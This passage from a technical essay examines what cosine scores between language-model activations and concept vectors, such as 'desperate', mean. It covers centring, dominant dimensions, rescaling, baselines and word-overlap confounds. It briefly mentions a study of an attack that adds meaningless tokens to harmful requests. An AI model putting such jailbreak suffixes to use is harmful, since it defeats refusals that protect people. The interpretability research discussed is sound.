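Centring also makes the score depend on the texts that supply the average. The table assumes an average over neutral texts. If half the reference texts contained the concept, the average would move 0.5 along the vector, and the neutral and concept texts would score −0.16 and 0.16. The reference activations should also come from the same layer, token position and chat format as the activation being scored. A colon before a reply has its own typical activation, and subtracting an average over story tokens would leave much of it in place.

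### Dominant dimensions

A shared mean is the easier problem to fix. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into the contribution of each entry in the vector. In BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, a handful of the 768 entries accounted for most of the average cosine in the most anisotropic layers. In XLNet's eleventh layer, one entry accounted for more than 99% of it.

They then removed the entries that contributed most to the cosine and checked whether the same pairs of tokens were still similar. In BERT's eleventh layer, the cosines calculated after removing just one entry explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. Yet setting the dominant entries to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions, so the cosine was mostly measuring something that the model barely used. The dominant entries responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in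 the input.

Centring removes large entries that are nearly constant, because they are part of the shared mean. It doesn't remove entries that vary widely from token to token. If we add to the constructed example a dimension that swings between +20 and −20 depending on punctuation and averages zero, the concept text's centred length rises from 3.16 to 20.25 and its score falls from 0.32 to 0.05. If the concept vector has a component of only 0.05 in that dimension, the swing raises or lowers the dot product by 1, which is as much as the concept contributes.

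Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral dialogues to find directions to remove from the concept vector. Variation in the activation along those directions then no longer affects the dot product, but it still contributes to the activation's length, so the cosine in the example would remain at 0.05.

Standardization deals with both parts by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The researcher then builds the concept vector from the standardized activations as well. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardization gave the best agreement with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied most. Replacing each entry by its rank also helped, though often less. For text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics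 for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes measuring anisotropy first to check whether cosine is reliable.

The models in the 2021 study are small and old, but newer models also have dominant directions. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B at the layer they examined. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 directions to reach the same share, although random pairs of activations had an average cosine of 0.99 in both models. A researcher therefore can't tell from that average alone whether centring will be enough. In Qwen3-8B, information about which language a text is in lay largely outside the two dominant directions, so an uncorrected cosine would give it little weight.

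### When the angle itself is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear models of the kind that recommend films, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Two such models can make identical predictions but differ in which items have high cosine similarity.

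Two items with vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6, and the predictions for a user with vector (3, 1) are 7 and 5. If we halve the first entry of both items and double the user's, the predictions are still 7 and 5, but the items become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Repeating the step changes the cosine to −0.6.

Whether the dimensions can be rescaled freely depends on the regularization used in training, which is a penalty on large numbers. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors doesn't fix the scale of each dimension. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A separate penalty on each set fixes the scales and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues add that unique cosines aren't necessarily the best measure of semantic similarity.

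Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the mismatch between training on dot products and measuring with cosines. Bouhsine correctly argues that the ambiguity disappears if an appropriate training objective constrains the vectors to length 1, but it remains in a model trained without that constraint. Normalizing the item vectors above after training still gives cosines of 0.6, 0 or −0.6.

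The exact rescaling trick mostly fails in a transformer's residual stream, because most current models divide an activation by a measure of its overall size before each layer uses it. Stretching one dimension changes that size, and the later weights can't fully undo this. They can compensate for a rotation of the whole space, which leaves the size unchanged, but a rotation doesn't change cosines either.

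Rescaling does work at the very end of the model. After the last normalization, the model multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and takes dot products with a stored vector for every possible output token. Doubling one factor and halving the matching entry in every output vector leaves all predictions unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that any invertible transformation of either the final activations or the output vectors can be undone by transforming the other. Cosines between these final vectors are therefore ambiguous in the same way as those in the film example.

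Steck and colleagues tested only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems throughout deep models, because different layers may be regularized differently. A weaker version of their claim seems likely to hold. A finished model's activations are fixed, so its cosines are reproducible, but the relative scale of its dimensions depends partly on training details unrelated to meaning. In GPT-2, for example, the dominant dimensions governed the cosine but barely affected the predictions.

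Rescaling a dimension of the activations matters more for some methods than others. If one dimension doubles, a linear classifier can halve its weight there and give the same answers. A difference-in-means vector doubles in that dimension too, so the dimension's contribution to the dot product quadruples. Standardizing both vectors cancels any such stretch. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. If a version treats stretched copies of a space as the same, an ordinary cosine isn't a property of the representation.

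### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the geometry so that concepts which can vary independently are at right angles. Language and grammatical gender are an example, since a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. They call the resulting replacement for the dot product a causal inner product. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate the usual formula, which uses the covariance matrix Σ of the model's output-token vectors. For an activation *h* and a concept vector *v*, the corresponding cosine is

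$$\cos_C(h,v) = \frac{h^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma\, h}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

The dot product of *h* with a token's output vector is the token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The formula gives the correlation, across the whole vocabulary, between the logits from *h* and the logits from *v*. An activation scores high on "desperate" if it raises and lowers the same output tokens as the "desperate" vector does. Rescaling the final space doesn't change this score, because it leaves all logits unchanged.

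The remedy rests on several assumptions:

- The theory applies to the vector that the model multiplies with its output-token vectors. In a middle layer, later layers still have to process the activation, so the link to output tokens is indirect.
- It defines a concept through pairs of single tokens that differ only in that concept. Nguyen and Leng object that truthfulness has no such pair, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, for example in their first letters and their rank in a pack of cards.
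- The covariance formula counts every vocabulary entry equally, so a rare word fragment matters as much as "the". It works only if independent concepts are uncorrelated across that list.

Nguyen and Leng build concept vectors from paired prompts instead of token pairs. They take the difference between the activations of each pair, scale the differences to equal length and add them up. They try both the ordinary geometry and the one based on Σ. Paired prompts make the method usable for truthfulness, but applying Σ to earlier layers is a modeling choice that the original theory doesn't justify. For a mid-layer emotion score, standardization has a weaker theoretical basis but is easier to defend.

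### Frequent words

Word frequency can also distort a cosine. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgments of whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences of a pair. They counted a cosine above 0.8, a cutoff tuned on training data, as "same meaning". Among the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cutoff.

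The effect persisted after controlling for how many senses a word has. The vectors of frequent words spread over a larger region, which probably explains part of the effect. Adding word frequency to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings barely improved the prediction. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a later method that discounts a vector's length according to word frequency and reportedly corrects the underestimate.

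These results concern pairs of words, and the 2022 experiments used only BERT, so they don't establish the same bias for concept vectors in current models, but they do give a reason to check for it. A desperate message in everyday words might score lower than an equally desperate one in rarer words. A researcher could test this by matching test texts for word frequency.

### Angle against length

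Cosine similarity ignores the activation's length, which would be a mistake if length encoded the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by training linear classifiers on activations from seven models, using one dataset each for truthfulness and toxicity and two for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained one classifier on the full activations, one on the activations scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone. Scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The classifiers trained on length alone were 45% to 58% accurate, close to chance.

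This is good evidence that the angle carries most of the information about these concepts. The test was fairly easy for the Llama and Qwen models, because their last-token activations varied in length by less than 10% on average. Gemma-2-9B was a harder test, with 53% variation, and gave the same result, although its classifiers were less accurate to begin with, at 58% to 75%. The result doesn't justify using an uncentred cosine, because a classifier can compensate for a shared mean by learning its own direction and cutoff, and a fixed concept vector can't.

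However, discarding length loses information. A projection measures how far a text departs from the average along the concept vector, while a centred cosine measures that distance relative to the text's whole departure. Suppose a long complaint departs from the average by 1 along the "desperate" vector and by 4 at right angles to it, while a short remark departs by 0.5 along the vector and by 1 at right angles. The complaint has the larger projection, 1 against 0.5, but the remark has the larger centred cosine, 0.45 against 0.24. The projection is probably the better choice for a monitor that should react to the strongest signal, and the cosine for judging what a text is mainly about.

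The centred cosine is especially likely to mislead for very bland texts, whose activations are close to the average. If a text's activation differs from the average by a vector of length 0.1, and the component of that vector along the concept vector happens to be 0.05, the text scores 0.5. Reporting the length of the centred activation next to the score would expose such cases.

Projections also have drawbacks. Their scale differs between layers and models, and an unusually long activation can have a large projection without being closely aligned with the concept vector. Centring shifts all projections on one vector by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order, but it can change the order of cosines. How far the two metrics disagree also depends on the model. If two activations have equal uncentred projections and the shorter has a cosine of 0.30, the longer would have a cosine of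 0.28 if it were 8% longer and 0.20 if it were 53% longer.

An activation's length also affects how well the model predicts text. Aparin and Gaintseva changed activations during text generation to reach a chosen cosine with the concept vector, and measured perplexity, which rises as prediction gets worse. At a cosine of 0.5 with the original length kept, perplexity was 8.0 times its normal value, and making the activations 20% longer reduced this to 6.2 times. At a cosine of 0.7, the figures were 152 and 84 times, so the model was badly damaged at either length. The extra length changed performance on the concept tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for everything else the model has to represent, which is plausible but untested.

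## What a score of 0.3 means

A researcher can call a score of 0.3 weak or strong only by comparing it with something, and the obvious comparisons lead to different conclusions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random direction would almost never score 0.3. Sofroniew and colleagues plotted the emotion scores of their twelve messages on a scale that ends at 0.1. But in the constructed example above, a neutral text scored 0.29 before centring.

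### Compared with a random direction

Suppose we replace the concept vector with a random vector of length 1, drawn so that every direction in *d* dimensions is equally likely. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that the vector's squared entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*. If we rotate the space until the activation lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the random vector. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*.

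At *d* = 4,096, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. The chance that a random direction scores higher than 0.3 is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Some studies use the standard deviation to set their thresholds. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations, or 0.108 at 768 dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses two, which is only about 0.03 in its three models.

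The calculation is correct, even for anisotropic activations, but it shows only that the concept vector is not a uniformly random direction, which was already expected. Researchers compute concept vectors from activations, so the vectors tend to lie in the directions where activations vary most. Two vectors that both lie there can have a large cosine without sharing any meaning.

The typical cosine between two such vectors depends on the effective dimension. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their *i*-th principal direction, then

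$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension, *d*_eff, equals *d* when the variance is the same in every direction and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in a single direction. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum optimization, includes a lemma showing that the typical cosine is about 1/√*d*_eff. With an effective dimension of 11, a score of 0.3 is one standard deviation from zero instead of 19. In Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found 98% of the variance in two directions, so the effective dimension is at most about 2 and the lemma gives a typical cosine of at least about 0.7. The lemma is only approximate for such small values, but two random directions in a plane also have a typical cosine of about 0.7.

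Whether a cosine of 0.3 is unusual depends on which random directions it is compared with. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with two sets of 320 random directions. Cosines with uniformly random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014, as 1/√*d* predicts for activations with *d* dimensions. When the random directions came from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, the standard deviation was 0.34, so a cosine of 0.3 with one of these directions is unremarkable. A vector lying entirely within those eight dimensions would give a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35, so roughly nine tenths of the anti-sycophancy vector's squared length must lie there.

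A researcher can also measure the effective dimension by dividing one by the square of the spread of cosines. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for directions in the space of a model's parameters. Applying the same method to centred activations of unrelated texts would show whether 1/√*d* is close to the right scale for judging a cosine.

### As a share of the activation

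An activation of length 10 with a score of 0.3 extends 3 along the concept vector and √91, or about 9.54, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squares of these two lengths add up to the activation's squared length, 9 + 91 = 100, so the concept vector accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the squared length. This is a small share, but it is about 370 times the average for 4,096 perpendicular directions, which is 0.024%.

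A score of 0.3 can also come from a vector that tracks its concept perfectly. The activation at the end of a message about an eviction may represent the money problem, the housing problem, the request for help, the language and the chat format, as well as desperation. Suppose it is the sum of 11 components of equal length, all at right angles to one another, and one of them is desperation. The activation is √11 times as long as each component, so its cosine with each is 1/√11, or about 0.30. Without the desperation component, its cosine with the desperation vector would be 0. If every text with desperation scored 0.30 and every text without it scored 0, the score would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

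With 25 equal components, the maximum score is 0.20, and with 100 it is 0.10. Errors in estimating the concept vector lower it further. The maximum rises if the concept is stronger than the other components, but not in proportion. In the example, doubling the desperation component raises the score from 0.30 to 0.53, and tripling it raises the score to 0.69.

A score of 0.3 means that the concept vector's direction accounts for 9% of the activation's squared length. These percentages can't simply be added across concepts, because concept vectors can overlap. An activation can score 0.3 on at most 11 directions at right angles to one another, since 12 would account for 108% of its squared length. But it could score 0.3 on 20 vectors for near-synonymous emotions, because they would all account for much the same 9%.

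### Published scores

The emotion-vector studies show most of their scores in plots, so the ranges below come mainly from axes and color scales. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) repeated part of the original study on Llama 3.1 8B and used the scales in the original's plots for comparison. *Gemotions* is an open replication on Google's Gemma-4-31B. All three studies centred their concept vectors, but apparently not the activations they scored.

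| Study | Model and layer | What the researchers scored | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds depth | Colon before the reply, twelve emotional messages | −0.10 to 0.10 (color scale) |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds depth | Colon before the reply, messages in which only a number changes | About −0.08 to 0.08 (axis) |
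| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, middle layers | Descriptions of activities, on the "blissful" vector | −0.02 to 0.04 (axis) |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 21 of 32 | Last token, messages in which only a number changes | −1.5 to 2.0 (axis) |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma-4-31B-it, layer 40 of 60 | 10,000 samples of general text and chat | 0.036 to 0.062 (averages for the ten highest emotions) |

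A color scale can hide extreme values, because anything above 0.10 may have the same color as 0.10. The second row is safer evidence, and it also suggests that emotion scores in Sonnet 4.5 are small. A score of 0.10 means that the concept vector's direction accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length, about as much as one of 100 equal components would. Compared with these scores, 0.3 would be very unusual for Sonnet 4.5, and the first thing to check would be whether the researcher had measured it the same way.

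The values in Hong's range can't be cosines, although the axis labels them that way, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the larger values to longer activations in Llama, but activation length doesn't affect a cosine. It does affect a projection, so the numbers are presumably projections. Hong's ranking of emotions within a message would be the same with cosines, because converting a message's projections to cosines divides them all by the same activation length. The intended emotion ranked first for 9 of the 12 messages, and its average rank was 1.33. But the range isn't good evidence that Llama represents emotions more strongly than Claude.

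*Gemotions* reports averages over ordinary text. It calls them projections, but their size suggests that the author normalized them in some way. The "desperate" vector averaged 0.048 on a general text collection and 0.050 on chat logs, so a message that scored 0.05 on "desperate" in this model would be average. "Reflective", "lonely" and "grief-stricken" also ranked in the top four on both. The two collections are unlikely to express equal desperation and equal loneliness, so these values are probably offsets that the vectors have on any text.

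### Cosines on a different scale

Cosines between two concept vectors can be much further from 0 than 0.3. Adam Hollowell, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reports 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared". In *Gemotions*, "disturbed" and "smug" have a cosine of −0.80. These values don't show whether 0.3 is low for a text, because a concept vector is averaged over a thousand or more stories and has a contrast subtracted. This removes most of what is specific to any one story, while a single activation still contains all of it. In the example with 11 components, two well-estimated "desperate" vectors would have a cosine close to 1 with each other and 0.30 with every desperate text.

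Even cosines between concept vectors depend on how researchers built them. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained linear classifiers for ten emotions and found a cosine of 0.446 between the weights for "afraid" and "terrified", the closest pair. The corresponding figure for Hollowell's difference-in-means vectors is 0.933. The models also differ, but training classifiers to distinguish similar emotions can make their weights less alike.

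A cutoff of 0.3 or 0.8 from a search system can't be carried over to a concept score. Search engines compare texts using vectors called sentence embeddings. Many embedding models learn from pairs of texts that should be close together or far apart, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* recounts earlier work showing that such training spreads the vectors out. A language model's residual stream isn't trained for this purpose. Even among embeddings, the scale isn't fixed. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), their cosines shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√*d* after standardization.

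### What to compare a score with

Each of the following comparisons rules out a different explanation for a high score:

- Neutral texts, scored on the same vector, reveal its offset. If they average 0.29, a score of 0.30 means nothing.
- Texts about other concepts, scored on the same vector, reveal whether it responds to this concept in particular. An eviction message should score higher on "desperate" than a message about a dead dog, which is also sad and also asks for help.
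- Random directions, scored on the same text, catch gross errors. A real concept vector should beat them easily, so doing so is little evidence of meaning.
- Vectors built from shuffled labels, scored on the same text, show what the same texts and the same procedure produce when the labels carry no information.

The neutral and other-concept texts should match the tested text in format, length and token position. Scores from single tokens vary more than scores from averaged activations, and *From Encoding to Generation* treats their scales as not comparable. A single token's score can look extreme against a reference set of averages even when it is ordinary for a single token.

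Shuffled labels are a weaker control than they appear, because a vector computed from them can still be similar to the real concept vector. Luo and colleagues took the difference between the activations for the two texts in each pair. To shuffle the labels, they reversed each difference with a probability of one half before averaging. The cosines between the shuffled and real vectors had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of them were above 0.5.

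The reason is that each pair's difference has some component along the concept vector. When the signs are random, that component mostly cancels in the average, but so does everything else, and at the same rate. Scaling the average back to length 1 then undoes the shrinkage. If *dᵢ* is the difference for pair *i* and *u* is the real vector scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

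$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,\|d_i\|^2}}$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. For the vector above, *A* was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The standard deviation was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer, although all the models were from the Qwen family.

A text that scores 0.30 on the real vector would therefore typically score about 0.17 above or below zero on a shuffled one, from the shared component alone. If a score doesn't stand out from the scores on shuffled vectors, that may be because the shuffled vectors still contain the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing *A* and the cosines between the shuffled vectors and the real one. Comparing the vectors' lengths before scaling should also help. With 1,000 pairs, a shuffled average is only about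 1/32 as long as a typical single difference, while the real average keeps whatever the pairs have in common.

### Standardizing a score

Once there is a reference set, a researcher can express the score as a distance from its average. Let *c* be the text's raw score on concept *k*, and let *μₖ* and *σₖ* be the mean and standard deviation of the reference texts' scores on the same concept. The standardized score is

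$$z_k = \frac{c - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Scherbakov and colleagues usually apply this formula when they compare several concepts, to allow for the differences in average and spread that they warn about. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter:

| Concept | Raw score | Reference mean | Reference standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
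| Playful | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.015 | 4.0 |

The text looks more desperate than playful on the raw scores, but compared with ordinary text it is only slightly more desperate and much more playful. The offsets here are invented, but their signs are realistic. In *Gemotions*, "playful" had among the most negative scores on ordinary text, and "desperate" had among the most positive.

Scores need to be standardized when comparing changes in different concepts, but not when comparing texts on one concept, because the offset and spread are then the same for every text. Scherbakov and colleagues studied an attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request, and picked out the concepts whose raw cosines shifted most. Subtracting the score without the string from the score with it removes each concept's offset but not its spread, so concepts whose scores vary widely even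 without the attack are more likely to top that list.

The meaning of a standardized score of zero depends on the reference set. Scherbakov and colleagues studied coding agents on impossible tasks and standardized each concept's scores over all the tokens the model generated in an episode. Fear scores rose over the episodes in all three models they tested. But zero on this scale is the episode's average, so a model with a high and constant raw fear score would show a flat line at zero.

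Standardized scores can also lead researchers to overcount the concepts present in a text. If scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of texts score more than two standard deviations above the mean on any one concept. A researcher who scores one ordinary text on 171 emotions should therefore expect about four of them to exceed that level by chance. Real scores may have longer tails than a bell curve. If so, it is safer to report the text's percentile in the reference set.

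### How far emotional stories stand out from ordinary text

Hollowell applied this kind of comparison to a full set of emotion vectors. The study repeats the method of Sofroniew and colleagues on Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, 205,200 in all, and Hollowell measured Gemma's activations at layer 31 of 46. The overall arrangement of the vectors was similar to the original. For example, their largest axis of variation explained 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Sonnet 4.5, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81.

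For each emotion, Hollowell then compared scores on that emotion's own stories with scores on 47,274 documents of natural text. The scores were projections, not cosines, and the separation between the two sets was measured in standard deviations of the natural-text scores. It was at least 1.01 for all 171 vectors, with a median of 2.08. The largest separations were for "playful" (3.86), "lazy" (3.85) and "amused" (3.84). "Troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were all below 1.2. Hollowell attributes this to general distress being common in ordinary text.

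If natural-text scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of natural text scores above the average story at a separation of 1.01, and about 2% at 2.08. The groups differ clearly, but the score is a poor way to flag individual documents. Suppose one document in 1,000 is as emotional as the stories, and a monitor with a median vector flags every document that scores above the stories' average. It would catch half of the emotional documents but also flag about 2% of the rest, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

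Hollowell cautions that the result calibrates the scale of the scores but doesn't independently validate their meaning. The vectors come from the same stories, so high scores on those stories are expected. The calculation also doesn't use the names of the emotions, so if the labels "playful" and "sleepy" were swapped, both vectors would still separate from natural text by more than 3.8 standard deviations.

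The check is still useful because a vector can fail it. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state. They concluded that it had overfitted to its training texts, because its scores on natural documents were very low and its highest-scoring passages had little emotional content.

Checking what a high score means requires reading the texts that score high. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked 128,000 natural texts for each side of each of their concept pairs and kept the top 128, or 0.1%. They had a language model judge short passages around the most extreme tokens in each text. It found a passage that clearly expressed the intended concept in 49% to 54% of these top texts, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the concepts are rare, such as memory errors in code, so the sample may not have contained 128 good examples.

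## How shared words produce a high score

A text can score high on a concept vector because it shares words with the stories used to build the vector, even if it uses those words to say something different. "I'm afraid the kitchen closes at nine" is a polite apology, and "I'm not afraid of the dentist any more" describes a fear that has gone. If both sentences score as high on "afraid" as a message from someone who is frightened, the scores reflect the word "afraid" rather than the presence of fear.

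### How words enter the score

Words can affect both vectors in the cosine. The average differences that a difference-in-means vector keeps usually include differences in vocabulary. Scherbakov and colleagues counted words in 200 English stories about admitting an error and 200 about hiding one. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the stories about admitting an error and none of those about hiding one, while "admit" appears in 76 and 18 respectively. A vector built from these stories therefore points partly towards the activations that "sorry" produces in the model.

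The activation contains information about words because the residual stream at each token starts as that token's embedding. Later layers can cancel the embedding but need not, so the activation at "afraid" may keep much of the word's embedding even after the model has computed that the speaker is apologizing. Attention also copies information about a word to later tokens, so a shared word can raise the score at a full stop or at the colon before a reply.

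Related words can also produce a high score, because they tend to have similar embeddings. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell checked 300 of the emotion stories by hand and found none that used the word for its own emotion. An "afraid" vector built from such stories could still give a high score on the word "afraid" if that word's embedding is close to those of "panic" and "trembling".

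Sentences with opposite meanings can have a high cosine similarity because they share words. Suppose we represent "I am afraid", "I am not afraid" and "I am terrified" as vectors of word counts. "I am afraid" has a cosine similarity of 3/√12, or about 0.87, with "I am not afraid", but only 2/3, or about 0.67, with "I am terrified", which is much closer in meaning. A language model can do better because attention lets "not" change the activation at "afraid", but the effect of that one word has to outweigh the effect of everything the two sentences share.

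Negation can even raise a score. Hollowell notes that the emotion vectors also respond to negative contractions in ordinary text. This may be because stories about distress often describe what people can't do.

### The same word in two senses

Research on idioms had already raised the problem. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) used 32,200 English and Portuguese sentences to test whether models capture the meaning of phrases that can't be understood from their parts. "Eager beaver" means a hardworking person, so its vector should be closer to the vector for "hardworking person" than to the one for "impatient rodent", which replaces each word with a near-synonym. He, Garcia and colleagues concluded that the models they tested still relied on superficial clues from the words and did not yet represent idiomatic meaning accurately.

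Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the effect of a shared word against that of a shared meaning. They used nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or earlier: two sizes of GPT-2, BERT, ELECTRA, three sizes of Pythia and two of LLaMA-2. Their 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, came from a collection of sentences in which human annotators had labeled the sense of each word. They compared the activations at the target word in pairs of sentences under four conditions, illustrated here with "plant":

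| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (factory) | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (greenery) |
| Different word | "plant" (factory) and "factory" | "plant" (factory) and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, the same word in two different senses had a higher average cosine than two different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average over all layers was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. As expected, the same word in the same sense had the highest average and unrelated words had the lowest.

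They summarize the comparison in a lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{c_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - c_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{c_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - c_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

Here *c* is the average cosine in each condition. A positive ratio means that sharing a word raises the cosine more than sharing a meaning does. The ratio is easier to interpret if we assume that the two effects add up. If sharing the word raises the cosine by *w* and sharing the meaning raises it by *m*, the numerator is *w* − *m* and the denominator is *w* + *m*. The word's share of the total effect is then

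$$\frac{w}{w+m} = \frac{1+R_{\text{lex}}}{2}$$

The table applies this formula to the six models with published values for individual layers.

| Model | Ratio in the first layer | Word's share | Lowest ratio in any layer | Word's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 87% | 0.29 | 65% |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.75 | 88% | 0.27 | 64% |
| BERT | 0.66 | 83% | 0.21 | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 84% | 0.25 | 63% |
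| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 96% | 0.29 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 96% | 0.25 | 63% |

The ratio stays above zero at every layer of every model, so no choice of layer removes the effect. It is generally lower in later layers, but it doesn't fall steadily. In LLaMA-2-13B, the ratio is 0.26 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 20 and 0.26 again at the last layer. At layer 25 of 40, close to the depth the emotion studies used, it is 0.35, which means the word accounts for about two thirds of the total effect.

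These shares are rough. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from simple addition is below 0.04 in every model, but in LLaMA-2-70B the gap between the highest and lowest conditions is only about 0.09. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the comparison probably understates the effect of a shared meaning.

They also argue that the effect does not come only from the token embeddings, but their evidence for this is thin. In the six models that predict the next token and have published baselines, the ratio in the first layer exceeds the ratio for raw embeddings by 0.015 to 0.096. In BERT and ELECTRA, the first-layer ratio is lower than the ratio for raw embeddings. In deeper layers, the ratio falls well below that baseline in every model with published layer values. A simpler explanation is that most of the effect comes from the embeddings, and that the layers gradually add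 information about context.

The activations contain information about a word's sense. A classifier trained on GPT-2's activations distinguished the senses of 20 ambiguous nouns with 88.3% accuracy. But this information has little effect on the cosine between two whole activations, because the cosine reflects everything the activations have in common.

### From pairs of contexts to a concept vector

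The result for pairs of contexts doesn't carry over directly to a concept score. One reason is that Ait Hou and Hwa measured inside the feed-forward step of each layer, not in the residual stream. They found the same order of conditions in the outputs of the attention steps. Both steps add to the residual stream, so word identity very likely persists there too, but Ait Hou and Hwa didn't measure its share there.

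A concept score differs from the cosine between two contexts mainly because a concept vector is an average over many texts, with a contrast subtracted. A word's identity raises the score only to the extent that the vector points in that word's direction. If "sorry" occurs once in each of the 39 stories that contain it, and stories average 340 words, it makes up about one in every 1,700 words of the stories about admitting an error. A word this rare can hardly affect the vector's direction. Vocabulary matters when many related words shift the vector the same way, as "sorry", "apologize" and "mistake" probably do. One ambiguous word should therefore affect a concept score less than it affects the cosine between two contexts, but a passage full of related vocabulary could affect the score a lot.

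Scherbakov and colleagues tested this directly on 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3-8B. They gave each word a polarity, which measures how closely it aligns with the words that distinguish the two poles of a concept pair, and correlated polarity with the token's projection onto the concept vector. The correlation with the current word's polarity fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the polarity of the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22. At the depths where researchers usually measure, a token's score therefore depends much more on the preceding words than on the token itself. Hollowell's emotion vectors fit this pattern, since they rarely peak on the emotion word even in documents that contain it.

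This makes it unlikely that a mid-layer concept vector only detects the current word. But it doesn't show that the vector responds to the meaning of the preceding words. Words like "sorry" mostly occur where someone really is admitting an error, so the score would correlate with them whether the vector responds to that meaning or just to the words themselves.

### A classifier that only counts words

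Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do with vocabulary alone and no language model. They represented each English story by its TF-IDF values, which measure how often each word and each pair of adjacent words occurs, weighted toward those that occur in few stories. They then built a difference-in-means vector from these values and projected held-out stories onto it.

Across the 1,036 concept pairs, this classifier had a median AUROC of 0.986, and 92% of pairs exceeded 0.90. Removing 107 common function words such as "the" and "to" lowered the median only to 0.984, so the separation doesn't depend on them. In the pairs tested with shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.50.

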